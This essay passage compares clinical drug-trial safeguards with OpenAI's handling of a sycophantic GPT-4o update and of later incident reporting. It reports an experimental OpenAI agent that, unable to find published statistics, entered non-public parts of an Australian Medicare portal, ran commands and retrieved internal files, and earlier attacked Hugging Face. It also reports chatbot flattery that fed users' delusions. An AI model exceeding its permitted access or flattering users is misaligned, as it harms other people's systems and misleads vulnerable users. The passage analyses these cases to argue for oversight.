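Random assignment, which OpenAI already used, would not have shown whether GG was harming people. An A/B test of HH against GG, both flattering versions of the chatbot, could have found no difference in distress even if both were causing harm. Drug researchers have a similar problem when they compare a new drug with an old one that nobody has properly tested. To measure GG's effects, OpenAI would have needed to compare its users with people who used an earlier, blunter version or no chatbot at all.

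A monitoring committee might have postponed the update, depending on what it was shown. If it had seen only the A/B results, it would have had no reason to object. If it had also seen the Model Behavior team's doubts, it would have had less reason than OpenAI's managers to dismiss them, because its members would have had no stake in the launch. Its decision would also have been easier than a clinical trial committee's, because postponing a personality update does not deny anyone a cure.

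Prompt review of users' reports might have worked earlier than any other safeguard. Drug companies must promptly review any safety information they receive about a drug under trial, whatever its source. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders began getting strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that nobody was yet searching conversations for psychological distress. Searching for it in March might have led the company to question GG as well.

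Users who had been asked for consent would have known they were trying out a new personality, and might have wondered why the chatbot was suddenly praising them so highly. Asking for consent would not, however, have revealed anything about the flattery itself.

### What became of the promised changes

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which users could opt in to try some updates first. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers and announce even subtle updates.

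The evidence is strongest for the promise of new tests. OpenAI published sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025, and in October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. OpenAI estimated that an October update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real use. Independent psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

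However, OpenAI did not specify in October what score on the new tests would stop a release, and it did not name any launch that had failed one. The opt-in phase is even harder to trace. OpenAI had promised it only "in some cases", so it could skip the phase every time without breaking its promise, and it did not mention one in its October account of how it improves and checks its models. Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI now measures more, but not that a bad result would stop a popular update.

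The temptation remains. That same October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four of them, he said that the safer version was not connecting with users. The accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A manager with that target is a poor substitute for a monitoring committee, even though it isn't wrong for a company to want more users.

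### Deadlines for reporting harm

Drug companies must also report suspected harm during trials of investigational new drugs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting*, if a patient has a serious and unexpected reaction and there is evidence that the drug may have caused it, the company has 15 calendar days from deciding that the reaction qualifies to notify the FDA and all the researchers it supplies with the drug. Serious reactions include death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and, where medical judgement supports it, drug dependency. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the company must notify the FDA within seven days of first receiving the information.

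A single case can be enough to require a report if the reaction is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as some liver injuries are. For more common events, such as heart attacks in elderly patients, the company has to report them when they occur more often in the group taking the drug. Filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, so lawyers have one less reason to delay it.

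OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows what can happen without such a system. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files.

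Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give the dates. As Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out:

- The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time.
- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.
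- The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find and record the breach, and at least another 29 to report it. If the 15-day rule had applied from 12 August, the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent it. But the rule would have set no deadline for finding the breach, because the company's duty to report starts only once it knows. A reporting rule therefore does little for the people affected unless the company is also looking for harm.

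OpenAI had begun that review because its agent broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's monitoring was slow in that case too. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who said that the agent spent days on the attack and that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

The recipient of a report also matters. A drug company sends its reports to a particular division of the FDA, in a set format. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach only nine days after the email. The government was responsible for some of that delay. In the September email, OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the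 model had retrieved. Investigators often learn more as they go, so the drug rules require companies to send follow-up information as soon as they have it.

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. Under the drug rules the breach would not have counted as a serious event, because nobody was physically hurt. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, but it focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk and would probably not have covered the breach either. Rules for AI agents need their own definition of harm, one that includes unauthorised access to other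 people's computers.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the access and for the company's response. In November the Australian government announced a regulator for frontier AI, with financial penalties. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes plans that would require companies to notify the government rapidly of incidents such as "misaligned behavior" (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended). This requirement would have covered the Medicare breach, although a precise deadline would be easier to enforce than "rapid" notification.

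The breach also exposes a weakness in staged release. A drug in a phase 1 trial reaches only the volunteers, but OpenAI's model reached an overseas government server before the company had released it to anyone. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how many people each stage of an agent's release exposes. The systems the agent can connect to matter more, and OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

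### The case against copying drug trials

OpenAI replaced HH for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, while a patient who has swallowed a pill has to wait for the body to clear it. Being able to replace software this quickly is a good reason to accept shorter and smaller trials for chatbots, but a rollback helps only after somebody notices the problem, and only if the previous version is safe. OpenAI noticed within days because users complained loudly, but the version it restored was arguably not safe. A rollback also doesn't help someone who has already left a job or stopped taking medicine on a chatbot's advice.

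Long trials would have drawbacks too. A phase 3 trial takes at least a year, and GPT-4o had five major updates in about that time, so by the end of the trial the results would have described a version that nobody used. A long trial can also keep people on the more dangerous product. If OpenAI had needed two years to prove that GPT-5 was safe, its users would have spent those years with the more flattering GPT-4o. But people could easily have waited a week for HH's improvements, and a week was long enough to test whether it praised bad ideas. How long a trial should last depends on what users lose by waiting, which is usually little when the change is a new personality.

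The most serious difficulty is that some harms appear only at scale, which is part of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. No group of volunteers, however large, would have shown what happens when half a school's pupils use the same chatbot for their essays. People also find uses that no tester imagined. OpenAI wrote that people had used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much less a year before the April update, so a careful trial in early 2024 could have missed that use.

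Drug regulators have the same problem, so they add a fourth phase to the trials done before approval, in which researchers keep studying a drug after it is approved. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after FDA approval, because a later trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers could detect the increase because the trial had a comparison group.

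AI companies could arrange something similar cheaply by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on the older version for several months after a launch. Engineers already do this to measure slow changes in revenue. It would be wrong to keep anyone on a version with a known fault, and the comparison would not detect harm to a whole school or society, because both groups would belong to it. But it could show whether people who talked to the new version every day were lonelier or more deluded by the summer, which OpenAI could not have learned from a few days of thumbs-up ratings in April.
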